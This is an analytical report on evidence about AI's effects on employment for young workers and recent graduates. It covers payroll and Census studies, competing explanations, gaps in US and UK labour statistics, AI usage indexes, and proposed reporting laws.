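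To measure results after graduation, the researchers used Post-Secondary Employment Outcomes, a Census Bureau programme that links college records to earnings records. The education analyst Hill (2026) reports in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market* that the paper lists 142 majors with at least 1,000 graduates each between 2018 and 2022. The analysis also included smaller fields and double majors. The researchers sorted majors into ten groups by exposure to AI and compared successive graduating classes, with 2022 as the base year and graduates of less exposed majors as the comparison group.

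Employment among graduates of the most exposed majors initially fell 5 percentage points relative to the trend in less exposed majors, and their earnings fell 13%. Employment here means any paid work, however brief, in the quarter immediately after graduation. Hill notes smaller declines in other exposed groups, as one would expect if exposure mattered.

Earnings fell partly because fewer graduates found jobs in the information sector and professional services, and more worked in shops, hotels and restaurants. The gap narrowed with time after graduation, and the classes that graduated after ChatGPT's release changed jobs more often. Orr and colleagues think some graduates took a poor first job and then moved to a better one. Neither employment nor earnings fully recovered for the most exposed group during the period the study covered.

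The findings can be checked by using different exposure scores. McClure describes the four that Orr and colleagues used: the scale based on halving the time for a task, a version limited to an occupation's core tasks, a score based on what people ask Claude to do, and the share of a major's graduates who work in the most exposed fifth of occupations. McClure plotted the paper's published data for each major and found that, on all four scores, greater exposure generally went with worse changes in employment and earnings between 2022 and 2024. Some unexposed majors also did badly, including intercultural and international studies.

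Changing the score does not separate AI's effects from those of other causes that affect the same majors. Hill points out that earnings in the most exposed group had weakened before ChatGPT, so the 13% may include a decline that had already begun. The study also measures changes rather than levels. McClure added figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found that computing graduates still earned more than most others early in their careers.

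The timing casts some doubt on the idea that AI took over graduates' work. Orr and colleagues describe a "fairly immediate" deterioration after ChatGPT's release, and Tucker found an immediate drop in hiring. Yet in September 2023 fewer than 4% of businesses told the Census Bureau they used AI to produce goods or services. Employers may have held back from hiring because they expected AI to improve, or staff may have used chatbots without their managers' knowledge. Or something else may have hurt the same jobs at about the same time.

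This paper is one of the better arguments for government measurement in American research on AI and jobs. It required degree and earnings records for the same people across employers, which a university or an AI company could not easily have assembled.

### Could something else explain the decline?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several other possible causes by adjusting their estimates for features of each occupation. The figures below compare workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed fifth, from November 2022 to June 2026. They come from firms that ADP served continuously from 2018.

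| Adjustment | Employment gap, percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Working from home | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 |
| All three together | −8.0 |

US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and firms tend to hire less when borrowing costs more. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction jobs, mostly have low exposure to AI. Adjusting for this sensitivity hardly changes the gap, which also kept widening after rates stabilised and then fell. The adjustment is limited because its measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods. Using a different method, Tucker concluded that monetary policy might account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment, though not for the sudden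 drop in hiring.

Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back in 2022 and 2023, but this probably does not explain the whole gap. The gap is essentially unchanged when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations, and only slightly smaller when they leave out technology firms.

There was also a broader boom. In the firms that ADP served continuously from 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the boom by late 2022, but the other 17 took relative employment below its starting level, so the fall was more than a simple correction. The earlier rise is still a reason for caution, because it shows that employment in these groups of occupations can diverge widely for reasons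 other than chatbots.

A 2022 change in the tax code stopped companies from immediately deducting research and development costs, including software development, which made programmers more expensive to employ in the short run. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not test the effect of this change directly, but they argue that it cannot explain a gap that remains when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded. This is reasonable, since the tax change should have had little effect on receptionists or bank tellers.

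Remote work may explain part of the decline in junior hiring, because managers may be reluctant to hire beginners they would have to train over video. Allowing for remote work removes only about 3 points of the gap in the payroll data, and young workers also lost ground in exposed jobs that are impractical to do from home. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that remote work accounts for much more of the apparent effect of AI in data from online professional profiles and job advertisements. When the Stanford team applied a similar method to the payroll data, exposure to AI still predicted a decline in junior hiring. The disagreement therefore seems to come from the different data, and neither side has resolved it.

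**Education** is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap. With all three adjustments, the gap is 8 points, and its margin of error includes zero. The smaller estimate is the better one if pandemic schooling left recent graduates less prepared, or if demand for graduates weakened for reasons unrelated to AI.

But current AI systems are good at textbook knowledge, so education may be part of how AI affects jobs. If so, controlling for education would remove some of the effect the researchers want to measure. It is hard to tell from the data whether to control for it, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% of workers with a degree. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present the two estimates, 18 and 9 points, as a range and do not claim that AI caused either.

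A weak job market could also hurt beginners even without AI. Hiring has slowed at all ages while layoffs have stayed low, and people looking for a first job depend most on new vacancies. *Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, reports that unemployment has risen over three years among both young graduates and young people without degrees. Those without degrees work in jobs less exposed to AI, so the institute doubts that AI is driving the weakness. This is a fair objection to blaming AI for the whole slump, but it does not explain why exposed jobs have fared worse than others within the same age group, including among jobs that need no degree.

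### Studies that find no clear effect

Studies of the whole labour market have mostly found little sign of job losses caused by AI. Researchers at Yale University's Budget Lab measured how the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of people in the most vulnerable occupations should have fallen. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the researchers instead found broad stability. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG, 2025) checked for effects using five measures of exposure to AI. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, EIG found that unemployment rose less among the more exposed workers, and its broad conclusion was the same whichever measure it used.

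Both results are compatible with the Stanford study, which also found no widespread job losses. Weaker employment among beginners in some occupations hardly changes the national mix of jobs. The San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* gives another reason why unemployment figures have stayed steady. It finds that young people's employment in exposed occupations fell mainly because fewer people, such as students, moved straight into a job from outside the workforce. Layoffs played a smaller part. The official unemployment rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, so it misses a graduate who stays on for another degree.

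*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) presents the most serious challenge because it covers the group thought to be most at risk, at a time when many firms were using AI. It uses the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate, to study graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year, so the paper compares summer 2026 with earlier summers. It also compares recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees.

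Neither comparison showed a significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment. The official unemployment rate leaves out graduates who want a job but are not actively searching. Including them made the rate nearly two points higher, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. There was some sign of higher unemployment in occupations that suit remote work.

These findings are strong evidence against a sudden collapse in graduate employment in 2026, but weaker evidence against a smaller, earlier decline. Fairlie and Wu compared the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers, most of which came after ChatGPT's release. If hiring fell in 2023 and stayed low, as Tucker's employment figures suggest, 2026 might not look unusual. Their measure also counts a graduate working in a restaurant as employed, whereas Orr and colleagues would detect the loss of earnings.

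Averaging across all graduates also dilutes the effect. If the most exposed tenth of majors contains a tenth of all graduates, a 5-percentage-point fall in those graduates' employment rate lowers the overall rate by only half a point, which could easily go undetected in the household survey.

Federal Reserve economists have become more willing to name AI as one cause. In a September Dallas Fed article, *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, Smith (2026) concludes that generative AI has reduced demand for positions whose tasks it can do more efficiently than people. In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, Ahn and Carollo (2026) find that the rates at which workers find and change jobs have fallen more for highly exposed workers than for others. The evidence is now good enough to justify concern about entry-level work in exposed occupations, but not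 to estimate how many jobs have been lost to AI. Politicians who quote the 19% as such an estimate are misusing it.

### What official data leave out

An ideal dataset would record everyone's age, occupation, pay and employer every month, along with what that employer uses AI for. The federal government collects nearly all of this information, but in separate places. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Beech, 2026), written for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research organisation, surveys the main sources.

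| Source | Useful for | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Linked wage records | Following workers from one employer to the next | No occupations; 4–6 months late |
| Current Population Survey | Monthly figures by occupation and age | Too few people in any one occupation |
| Unemployment insurance claims | Weekly signs of job loss | Many unemployed people never claim |
| Current Employment Statistics | Monthly jobs and hourly pay from employers' payrolls | No occupations or ages |
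| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics | Detailed employment and pay by occupation | Annual |
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Firms' use of AI | No link to what happens to their workers |

The most serious problem is that wage records don't include occupations. Employers file these records every quarter with state agencies, which send them to the Census Bureau. The Bureau can see that a person left a bank and joined a supermarket, but not whether that person had been a teller or a software engineer. Both of its studies therefore used substitutes for occupation. Tucker scored industries, which group a hospital's surgeons with its receptionists, and Orr and colleagues scored majors. A growing number of states now also collect job titles, hours or places of work. If the remaining states did the same, such substitutes would no longer be needed.

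Another weakness is that government records lag private payroll data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues published results in August 2026 for payrolls up to June. The Census Bureau's wage records arrive four to six months late, and analysis can begin only then. McClure's plot of changes by major, based on the September 2026 paper, ends in 2024. A government that relied on its own records would learn about a sudden fall in hiring well after a private payroll company could have noticed it.

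The records also do not show which employers use AI. As Beech points out, federal surveys of AI adoption are not linked to data on workers' later employment, so researchers use measures of exposure to AI instead. ADP's data do not fill this gap, because the company removes firms' names before sharing the records with researchers.

### How large a fall could the household survey miss?

The monthly Current Population Survey records workers' occupations, so it could help detect early job losses, but its sample includes few people from small occupations. If the survey reached one in every 3,000 workers, for example, an occupation with 300,000 workers would supply about 100 respondents in a typical month.

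Chance alone makes that number vary. For a count of this kind, the standard error, a measure of typical random variation, is roughly the square root of the count:

√100 = 10 respondents, or 10%

A comparison of two separate months includes the random error in both:

√(100 + 100) ≈ 14 respondents, or 14%

By the usual 95% standard, statisticians treat a change as real only if it exceeds about 1.96 standard errors, which here is 28%. The occupation could lose more than 80,000 of its 300,000 jobs without the survey showing a statistically significant fall. The fall would have to be roughly 40% for the survey to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it.

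The calculation is simplified. The CPS interviews many of the same households more than once, which makes changes easier to detect, but it samples people in clusters, which usually makes estimates less precise. Analysts can reduce the error by combining a year of data. If that gave them three times as many different people, the threshold would fall from 28% to about 16%, but they would have to wait a year for the result.

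The survey is much worse at detecting job losses among young workers. If a tenth of the people in this occupation are aged 22 to 25, the survey would reach about ten of them. The standard error of a change in their employment between two months would be about 45%, so a fall would have to be nearly 90% to be statistically significant. A fall of 19%, the size of the shortfall in the Stanford study, would mean about two fewer young people in the survey.

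## Getting data on AI use and layoffs from companies

American officials have turned to companies for data on AI partly because official surveys are under strain. Response rates at the Bureau of Labor Statistics have plummeted, according to Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data*. Halving the number of replies raises the standard error by about 41%, and sending out more questionnaires would not correct any bias in who answers.

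In August 2025 President Trump fired the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), Erika McEntarfer, accusing her without evidence of rigging the data. Economists across the political spectrum warned that such interference could undermine confidence in the figures. Keith Sonderling, the acting labor secretary, instead attributes public distrust to BLS's large downward revision of job growth estimates after the 2024 election. The Senate has since confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a longtime BLS economist, as commissioner.

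The Federal Reserve relies on BLS jobs and inflation figures when it sets interest rates. Its chairman, Kevin Warsh, has questioned whether traditional statistics can keep pace with a changing economy, and in summer 2026 he launched a task force to explore new sources of data.

Companies hold much of the missing data, but it is split between AI developers, which can see what people ask their systems to do, and employers, which know whom they have hired and dismissed. Neither set of data is much use for detecting whether AI is displacing workers until someone links the two.

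### The Labor Department's agreements

In August 2026 Sonderling told Axios that "the government does not have the data" and that the Labor Department had signed memorandums of understanding with many technology companies. He named OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon among those sharing data on how businesses use AI and where they expect adoption to go.

Memorandums of this kind usually record what the parties intend to do and are often not legally enforceable. Sonderling promised to make the findings public, but outside researchers would also need the underlying figures and definitions to check them. Independent checks matter because Sonderling already expects AI mostly to assist workers and create new jobs, so his department is not a neutral judge of the evidence.

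The obvious place for the data is the AI Workforce Research Hub, which the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed the Department of Labor to establish. The Hub had not yet launched in December 2025, according to *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* (2025), a proposal for what the Hub might do from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. In July 2026 senators were still considering a bill that would require the department to set up such a hub, according to Senator Banks's office (2026), so the Hub still depended on the administration's plans.

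The think tank wanted the Hub to collect usage data from AI developers and employment data from payroll and hiring firms such as ADP and LinkedIn. Independent economists would analyse the linked data and publish regular forecasts. The agreements Sonderling described cover AI use. Without a link to employment records, the department could learn from them that accountants had doubled their use of chatbots, but not whether accounting firms had stopped hiring trainees.

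### How conversations become statistics

The Anthropic Economic Index is a good example of such data. Anthropic publishes it several times a year from records of how people use Claude. Suppose a user uploads a folder of receipts and asks for a monthly expense report. If Anthropic samples the conversation, Claude answers the same questions about it as about every other sampled conversation. The questions cover how complex the task was, how much Claude decided for itself, whether it succeeded, and whether the task was for work, study or personal use. Software also matches the conversation to a task and to the occupation that usually involves it, in this case probably bookkeeping. Anthropic publishes totals and averages but keeps the conversation private.

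Until recently, each edition relied on a single week of conversations. The March 2026 edition covered 5 to 12 February. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) switched to sampling some conversations every day. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May, so a sample from that week alone would have overstated how much people use Claude for tax. The spike is also mildly reassuring about the method, because tax conversations should be more common just before the deadline.

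Sorting conversations automatically works better for common tasks than for rare ones. Take a hypothetical sample of 10,000 conversations, of which 100 involve a paralegal's work. The classifier spots 90 of these, but also gives the paralegal label to 1% of the other 9,900:

90 correct + 99 incorrect = 189 conversations labelled as paralegal work

The classifier classified almost 99% of the conversations correctly, yet its count for paralegals is nearly double the true figure. Analysts could still follow changes over time if the errors stayed constant. But a new classifier might make different errors, and the shift in the counts could look like a change in the economy, much as the Census Bureau's new wording looked like a surge in adoption.

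Most of the published figures are also shares, but anyone studying displacement would want amounts, because a share can fall while the amount grows. If coding accounts for 300 of 1,000 conversations one year and 500 of 2,000 the next, its share falls from 30% to 25% while the number of coding conversations rises by two thirds.

### What the latest edition found

In the June data, Anthropic could identify an output in 93% of conversations in Claude's chat products. The most common were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Around 35% of weekday conversations and just under half of weekend conversations were personal, so a good part of the data is unrelated to work.

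The finding most relevant to employment is that people delegate more to Claude in Claude Code, a tool that can take on whole programming jobs and other computer work, than in the chat products. Anthropic rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code. About two thirds of that difference came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. The median chat user went back and forth with Claude 13 times to produce a blog post, while the median Claude Code user wrote one prompt. If more people move from chat to tools of this kind, the automation that Brynjolfsson and colleagues associated with weaker employment among young workers will become more common, even if people use AI for the same tasks.

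Anthropic also found that conversations matched to the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as much computing as those matched to the worst-paid third. Users in the better-paid group were more involved, with 1.53 times as many turns per conversation. Anthropic suggests that if people remain involved in the most valuable tasks, the pattern looks more like AI adding to labour than displacing it.

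That inference is weak because the data come from conversations, which always include a user. If one editor uses Claude to do the work that two editors used to do, the data will show a busy and engaged editor but not the colleague who lost their job. A fall in the number of users in an occupation might be a sign of job losses, but people also stop using Claude because they prefer a competitor.

The occupational labels also need careful reading, because they describe tasks rather than the people doing them. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot conclusively identify users' jobs. When it surveyed users and linked their answers to their activity, managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Managers apparently use Claude mostly for other tasks, so a table of usage by occupation would attribute much of their activity to programmers, writers or analysts.

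The survey, launched in April 2026, provides some of the missing data by asking people about their work. About 9,700 respondents remained after Anthropic dropped those with fewer than five sessions. Nearly six in ten expected AI to be able to do a larger share of their tasks in a year, and over a third expected it to be able to do most or nearly all of them. Early-career workers worried most about losing their jobs. Respondents who delegated the most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security.

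Those optimists are not representative of the workforce. Someone who has lost a job to AI has less reason to use Claude for work, and so is less likely to be in the survey. About 30% of respondents work in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of American workers. An analyst could correct for that by giving each of these respondents a weight of 4/30, or about 0.13, and raising the weight of underrepresented groups. But this would not correct for differences within an occupation, such as those between lawyers who use Claude regularly and lawyers who never do.

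The index also leaves out companies that use Claude through another firm's cloud service, because it covers only traffic that reaches Anthropic's systems directly. Those companies may include some of the large employers that officials most want to know about.

Anthropic also has an interest in the results, because it sells the product it is measuring and benefits if customers and governments believe that people use it for valuable work without losing their jobs. The company does publish less comfortable results, such as the worries of young workers, but it chooses the categories, the comparisons and the timing. In mid-November 2026 the index's public dashboard was still dated 26 June. Anthropic was free to leave it unchanged for nearly five months, whereas a statistics office would have to explain a similar gap in the unemployment rate to Congress.

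### The promise in New Delhi

At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, leading AI companies voluntarily committed to share anonymised, aggregated information about how people use AI, to help governments make policy on jobs and skills.

Anthropic's March and June editions fit the commitments' description. But the company had also published an edition in January, before the summit, so the later ones are poor evidence that the commitments changed anything. The Labor Department's agreements may produce data from OpenAI and Google, though they initially serve one government.

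Even if every company complied fully, researchers could not add their figures together. AI developers currently define their usage data in different ways, as the Foundation for American Innovation complains in *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026). One company's "writing" category may include emails that another counts as "office work". The commitments would be more useful if the companies agreed on a set of categories or a government set one.

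### What the senators asked for

In March 2026 nine senators from both parties wrote to the Labor Department, BLS and the Census Bureau, urging them to collect better data on AI and work. Their letter, published by Senator Young's office (2026), has no legal force. They suggested adding questions about AI to the monthly household survey and following a new group of young Americans over time. They also wanted to expand the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), in which employers report vacancies, hires and departures. Employers would also report the occupations and wages of the people they hired and lost, and how many hires, job postings and layoffs were directly related to AI.

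The Foundation for American Innovation supports most of this but objects to the changes to JOLTS. Only about 7,000 to 8,000 businesses complete the survey each month, and they mostly report simple totals. Answering questions about individual workers would take them much longer and might lower the response rate further. The foundation would rather add occupations to the states' wage records. For the household survey, it drafted three monthly questions asking whether people used generative AI for work, how often, and whether their employer provided it. Researchers could then compare the hours and earnings of users and non-users within one dataset, though the two groups would differ in other ways.

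Timing matters most for the survey of young people. BLS plans to begin interviewing a new cohort in 2027 and is already designing the questionnaire. If BLS leaves AI out of the first round, nobody will be able to reconstruct how those young people used it when they started work.

Three of the senators who signed the letter, Mark Kelly, Jim Banks and Todd Young, later proposed to put much of it into law through *The Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency (AI DATA) Act of 2026*. Some of the most important labour surveys are vulnerable because no statute expressly authorises them, according to a summary of the bill by Kelly's office. The bill would require the government to run JOLTS and report its results by occupation. It would also require the Census Bureau to ask about AI in BTOS and publish the answers every quarter for ten years. It does not fix the wording of the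 questions, so the Bureau could still change the term it uses for AI in the middle of a series, as it did in October.

In the House, the *AI Workforce Assessment and Research Enhancement Act* (2026), or AWARE Act, would add AI use to the subjects on which BLS must collect statistics under the 1913 law that created the Labor Department. BLS would have to start within 18 months of the bill becoming law. A committee approved the bill in June by 19 votes to 14, with only one Democrat in favour, according to the CHRO Association, a group for heads of human resources.

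### Asking AI providers to volunteer

Senators Mark Warner and Ted Budd introduced the *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (S. 4476) in April 2026. It would create a permanent channel through which AI providers and their large customers could send the Labor Department aggregated figures on the tasks people use AI for, broken down by place and, where feasible, by age. The department would combine these figures in a public database and write guidance on common formats and categories. It would also convene a working group on publishing labour data by both age and occupation, which would help with tracking young workers.

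Providers would have almost complete control over what they sent. They could decline to take part, and federal agencies could not hold that against them. They could not submit anything protected by their contracts or privacy policies, so a company could withhold data by promising its customers confidentiality. All data would be at least 91 days old. The only penalty would be a court order, which the department could seek if a company knowingly and wilfully misrepresented its figures.

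A less obvious weakness is that the department could not reveal which company had supplied which figures. Suppose Company A reports 1,000 conversations, 100 of them about coding. The next year Company B joins, with 500 conversations, 300 of them about coding:

| | All conversations | About coding | Coding share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1: Company A | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Year 2: Companies A and B | 1,500 | 400 | 27% |

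The public database shows coding almost tripling as a share of use, even though nobody has changed how they use AI. The department could fix this by publishing a separate series for companies that reported in both years, but with only a few participants, that might reveal which companies the data came from. A voluntary scheme with few members is therefore poor at measuring trends, which are the main reason to want the data.

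### Requiring employers to report

Warner had already proposed a much stricter measure for employers, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which he and Josh Hawley introduced in November 2025. It would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI's effects on their jobs to the Labor Department every quarter (Senator Warner's office, 2025). The reports would cover effects ranging from layoffs to new hires (Axios, *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill*, 2025), and the department would publish a summary. Members of both parties introduced a version in the House in June 2026 (Giella, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, 2026).

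Banks introduced the AI Workforce PREPARE Act in December 2025. It would require employers announcing a mass layoff to disclose whether AI was a substantial factor and estimate what percentage of the job losses it caused, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*. Other companies could share data voluntarily, with confidentiality protections and a public list of participants. The bill would also establish the Hub by law and fund forecasts of AI's effects on work. Its text calls for recommendations on giving researchers secure access to individual records held by BLS and the Census Bureau, and that access could be more useful than the layoff disclosures.

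None of these federal bills had become law by early December 2026.

| Bill | Who would supply the data | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| Workforce Transparency Act (S. 4476) | AI providers and large customers, if they choose | Went to a Senate committee, 30 April 2026 |
| AI DATA Act (S. 4742) | Households and businesses, through federal surveys | Went to a Senate committee, 10 June 2026 |
| AWARE Act (H.R. 9381) | Whomever BLS decides to survey | House committee approved it, 25 June 2026 |
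| AI Workforce PREPARE Act (S. 3339) | Employers, on layoff notices; other companies, if they choose | Senate subcommittee held a hearing, 29 July 2026 |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Major companies and federal agencies, by law | Sponsors introduced a House version, June 2026 |

### New York's unticked box

New York has already tried asking employers about AI. Under state and federal laws known as WARN Acts, employers must give workers and the state advance notice of mass layoffs. Since March 2025, New York has asked on its notice form whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers that tick the box must name the technology. According to the National Law Review, more than 160 companies filed notices in a little over a year, and none attributed their layoffs to AI or automation.

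Employers cited AI much more often outside the New York notices. Giella reports that Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tallies announced layoffs, counted 142,393 American job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026 for which employers gave AI as a reason. That was 21% of all the cuts it recorded, and well over twice the number at the same point in 2025. The tally is national and covers a later period than the New York figures, so the two need not match, but it is hard to believe that AI played no part in the layoffs at any of the more than 160 companies that filed notices in New York.

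A short calculation indicates how strong the New York result is. If 2% of employers filing notices were prepared to tick the box, the chance that none of 160 would do so is:

0.98¹⁶⁰ ≈ 0.04, or 4%

So the share of employers willing to tick the box is probably below 2%. The calculation doesn't measure how many had replaced workers with AI. An employer can gain from telling investors that AI has made it more efficient, but has little to gain from telling a state labour department that it replaced people with software. A company short of orders may also prefer to blame AI in public. The notices may therefore understate how many workers AI has displaced, while public announcements may exaggerate the number.

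The question is also vague. A bank that closes a call centre because customers now use its app, which includes a chatbot, could reasonably answer yes or no. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer quoted by Giella, said that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

Better guidance would still leave out people whom employers never hired. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, describes few layoffs but reduced hiring. The companies are all Anthropic customers, but the pattern agrees with the payroll studies.

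Other states are nevertheless copying the idea. Connecticut's requirement took effect in October 2026. California's governor signed a law on 30 September that requires employers to disclose when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, according to the law firm Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). The law takes effect in July 2027, after which the state will publish quarterly summaries of technological displacement. If employers answer as they have in New York, the summaries will show no such layoffs, and some readers will take that as proof that AI isn't causing job losses.

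New York's legislature has passed a broader bill, the AI Labor Information Act. According to the law firm Thompson Coburn, it would require all publicly traded companies, and any other business with more than 50 employees, to report annual estimates of how many people they displaced or hired because of AI, and of changes in hours. The Post-Journal reports that opponents say such effects are hard to attribute to AI and that the reports would burden businesses. Governor Kathy Hochul has until the end of 2026 to sign or veto the bill. If she signs it, the first reports are due on 1 March 2027, according to the National Law Review (2026).

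### When to compel an answer

Compulsory reporting works best for facts that companies already record and officials can check, such as whether a firm laid off 200 people and what their job titles were. The state can't establish what managers would have done without AI, and often the managers don't know either, so threatening them with a fine would produce more answers but not necessarily more accurate ones. It would make more sense to require job titles and hours in wage records, perhaps along with the number of staff who have paid AI accounts. Researchers could then compare similar firms to work out what caused the layoffs.

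It would still be hard to tell whether AI caused layoffs, but researchers could use the same definitions for every employer. Employers filling out New York's form have to make that judgment on their own, without a comparison group.

The Foundation for American Innovation concedes that matching payroll titles to official occupation codes takes effort, but expects this to burden businesses less than a duty to disclose AI's effects on jobs. A company of 60 people without an analyst would mostly have to guess how many hours AI saved or whom the company might have hired without AI.

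Mandatory reporting would suit AI providers better than small employers, because there are few providers, their records are already digital, and one provider's report can cover millions of users. A law could require each large provider to publish the same table every quarter, with total amounts of use as well as shares. That would remove the problem of companies joining and leaving, and make it harder for providers to stop publishing a set of figures when the results became awkward. The law would not cover models that people run on their own computers.

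Privacy limits how far such a requirement should go. Conversations with chatbots can include medical details or trade secrets, and a state that collected them could also use them for surveillance. Summary tables carry much less risk, but the risk grows as they become more detailed. If a table of legal work in a small city covers only one law firm, it reveals that firm's use of AI even without naming it. Agencies can withhold figures based on very few users, but this removes some of the local detail that makes the data useful.

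Getting data through cooperation is likely to be faster and more flexible than requiring it by statute. Sonderling could sign agreements while Congress was still debating bills, and a willing company can explain what its categories mean or change them when its product changes. Anthropic redesigned its data collection within a year as users moved from chatting to delegating long tasks, whereas a legal definition written in 2025 might have required it to keep counting chats.

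A department that relies on voluntary data needs the cooperation of its suppliers, including some companies that the government may want to regulate. It may hesitate to publish a finding that would lead OpenAI or Google to withdraw. Independent surveys offer some protection, because the department could compare workers' reports with the companies' data. The department also needs staff who can examine how a company's software sorts conversations and run their own tests on a sample. Otherwise, it would have to trust the companies' categories. The PREPARE Act would let it hire up to 20 AI experts, according to PolicyRisk.

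## Britain's AI and the Future of Work Unit and AI Economics Institute

The British government set up two bodies to study AI and work while the US Labor Department's research hub was still a plan. The AI and the Future of Work Unit opened in January 2026 and became part of the larger AI Economics Institute in June.

Before then the government had published little on the subject. In late 2025 the employment minister, Diana Johnson, told Parliament that the Department for Work and Pensions had made "no current assessment" of AI's potential effect on employment. Vickers, in *Is The UK Jobs Market Ready For AI's 'Transitionary Shocks'?*, quotes a Whitehall source who said officials had commissioned several pieces of research, none of it for publication.

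### The unit and its advisers

Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, announced the AI and Future of Work Unit on 28 January 2026. It sat in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) but led work on AI and jobs across government. *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched* (Markson, 2026) describes the unit's task as monitoring AI's effects on the economy and labour market, and advising on when new policies were needed.

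A panel from business, universities, civil society and trade unions advised the unit. One member, Mike Clancy, who leads the union Prospect, welcomed the unit but asked for a coordinated workforce plan. He warned that cutting junior jobs now could leave employers short of skilled staff later.

AISI housed the unit's research arm. The government had created AISI mainly to study the risks of the most advanced AI models. In a House of Lords debate in February, Lord Clement-Jones asked whether AISI had the expertise and resources for questions like these. The minister, Lord Leong, replied only that it was "well placed" to work with the unit, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2026). Leong also said the unit was monitoring the labour market "in real time", though four weeks earlier the unit had described its measures as still under development.

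### What the first assessment could not answer

On the day it opened, the unit published *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026), a review of existing evidence. It cited an International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate that about 70% of British workers are in occupations with tasks that AI could perform or improve. The American figure is about 60%, because services make up less of the US economy. In about half of the exposed British jobs, personal responsibility or the consequences of mistakes make employers less likely to leave the work to AI. The unit warned that nobody had extensively checked such exposure scores against what later happened to jobs.

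The British evidence on hiring was mixed. A working paper from King's College London found that a standard increase in exposure to AI was associated with 3.9% fewer job postings. The effect became clear about seven months after ChatGPT's release, but postings returned to their original level after about 20 months. That recovery is hard to reconcile with AI steadily replacing more workers as it improves. The consultancy McKinsey found that adverts for highly exposed occupations fell by 38% between 2022 and 2025, while adverts for the least exposed fell by 21%. Only the difference of 17 percentage points could be due to exposure, and some of that may have other causes.

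The most dramatic figure was a 44% fall in 2024 in the number of people aged 16 to 24 working in computer programming. The unit did not attribute this fall to AI, and noted that hospitality, which has little exposure to AI, accounted for 53% of British job losses between October 2024 and August 2025. It also cited a Danish study based on detailed records of individual workers, in which adopting AI had no measurable effect on pay or hours, even for heavy daily users.

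The unit concluded that these patterns were suggestive but did not show that AI caused them. It could not yet say which occupations and groups were most at risk, how many new jobs AI was creating, how quickly workers could move into them, or how the tasks within each job were changing. Ministers would need to know most of this to decide whom to retrain and for what.

Some of the assessment also soon became outdated. The unit relied on an estimate that the length of task an AI agent can complete in fields such as coding doubles about every seven months, or roughly triples in a year. In November 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the doubling time for largely software tasks was about 3.6 months, equivalent to a roughly tenfold increase in a year.

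### AISI's productivity experiment

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to fill part of the gap with a pilot experiment, described in *AI and the future of work*. The experiment tested how much a chatbot helps people with tasks common to many jobs.

AISI took the tasks from O*NET, the American database behind most exposure scores. O*NET also lists general activities found in many occupations and sorts them into four categories. AISI chose the most widespread activity in each category, then worked with outside experts to design an exercise for each activity that simulated a real situation but required no specialist knowledge.

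AISI aimed for a representative sample of the British workforce and recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. These participants are probably more at ease with computers than most workers, even if their ages and occupations match those of the workforce. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without a large language model released in early 2025. AI systems graded the answers, and people regraded some as a check.

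| Activity | Quality | Time taken | Points per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring processes, materials or surroundings | +22% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Drafting and specifying devices, parts and equipment | +23% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Organising, planning and prioritising work | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Interpreting information for others | No clear change | −42% | +102% |
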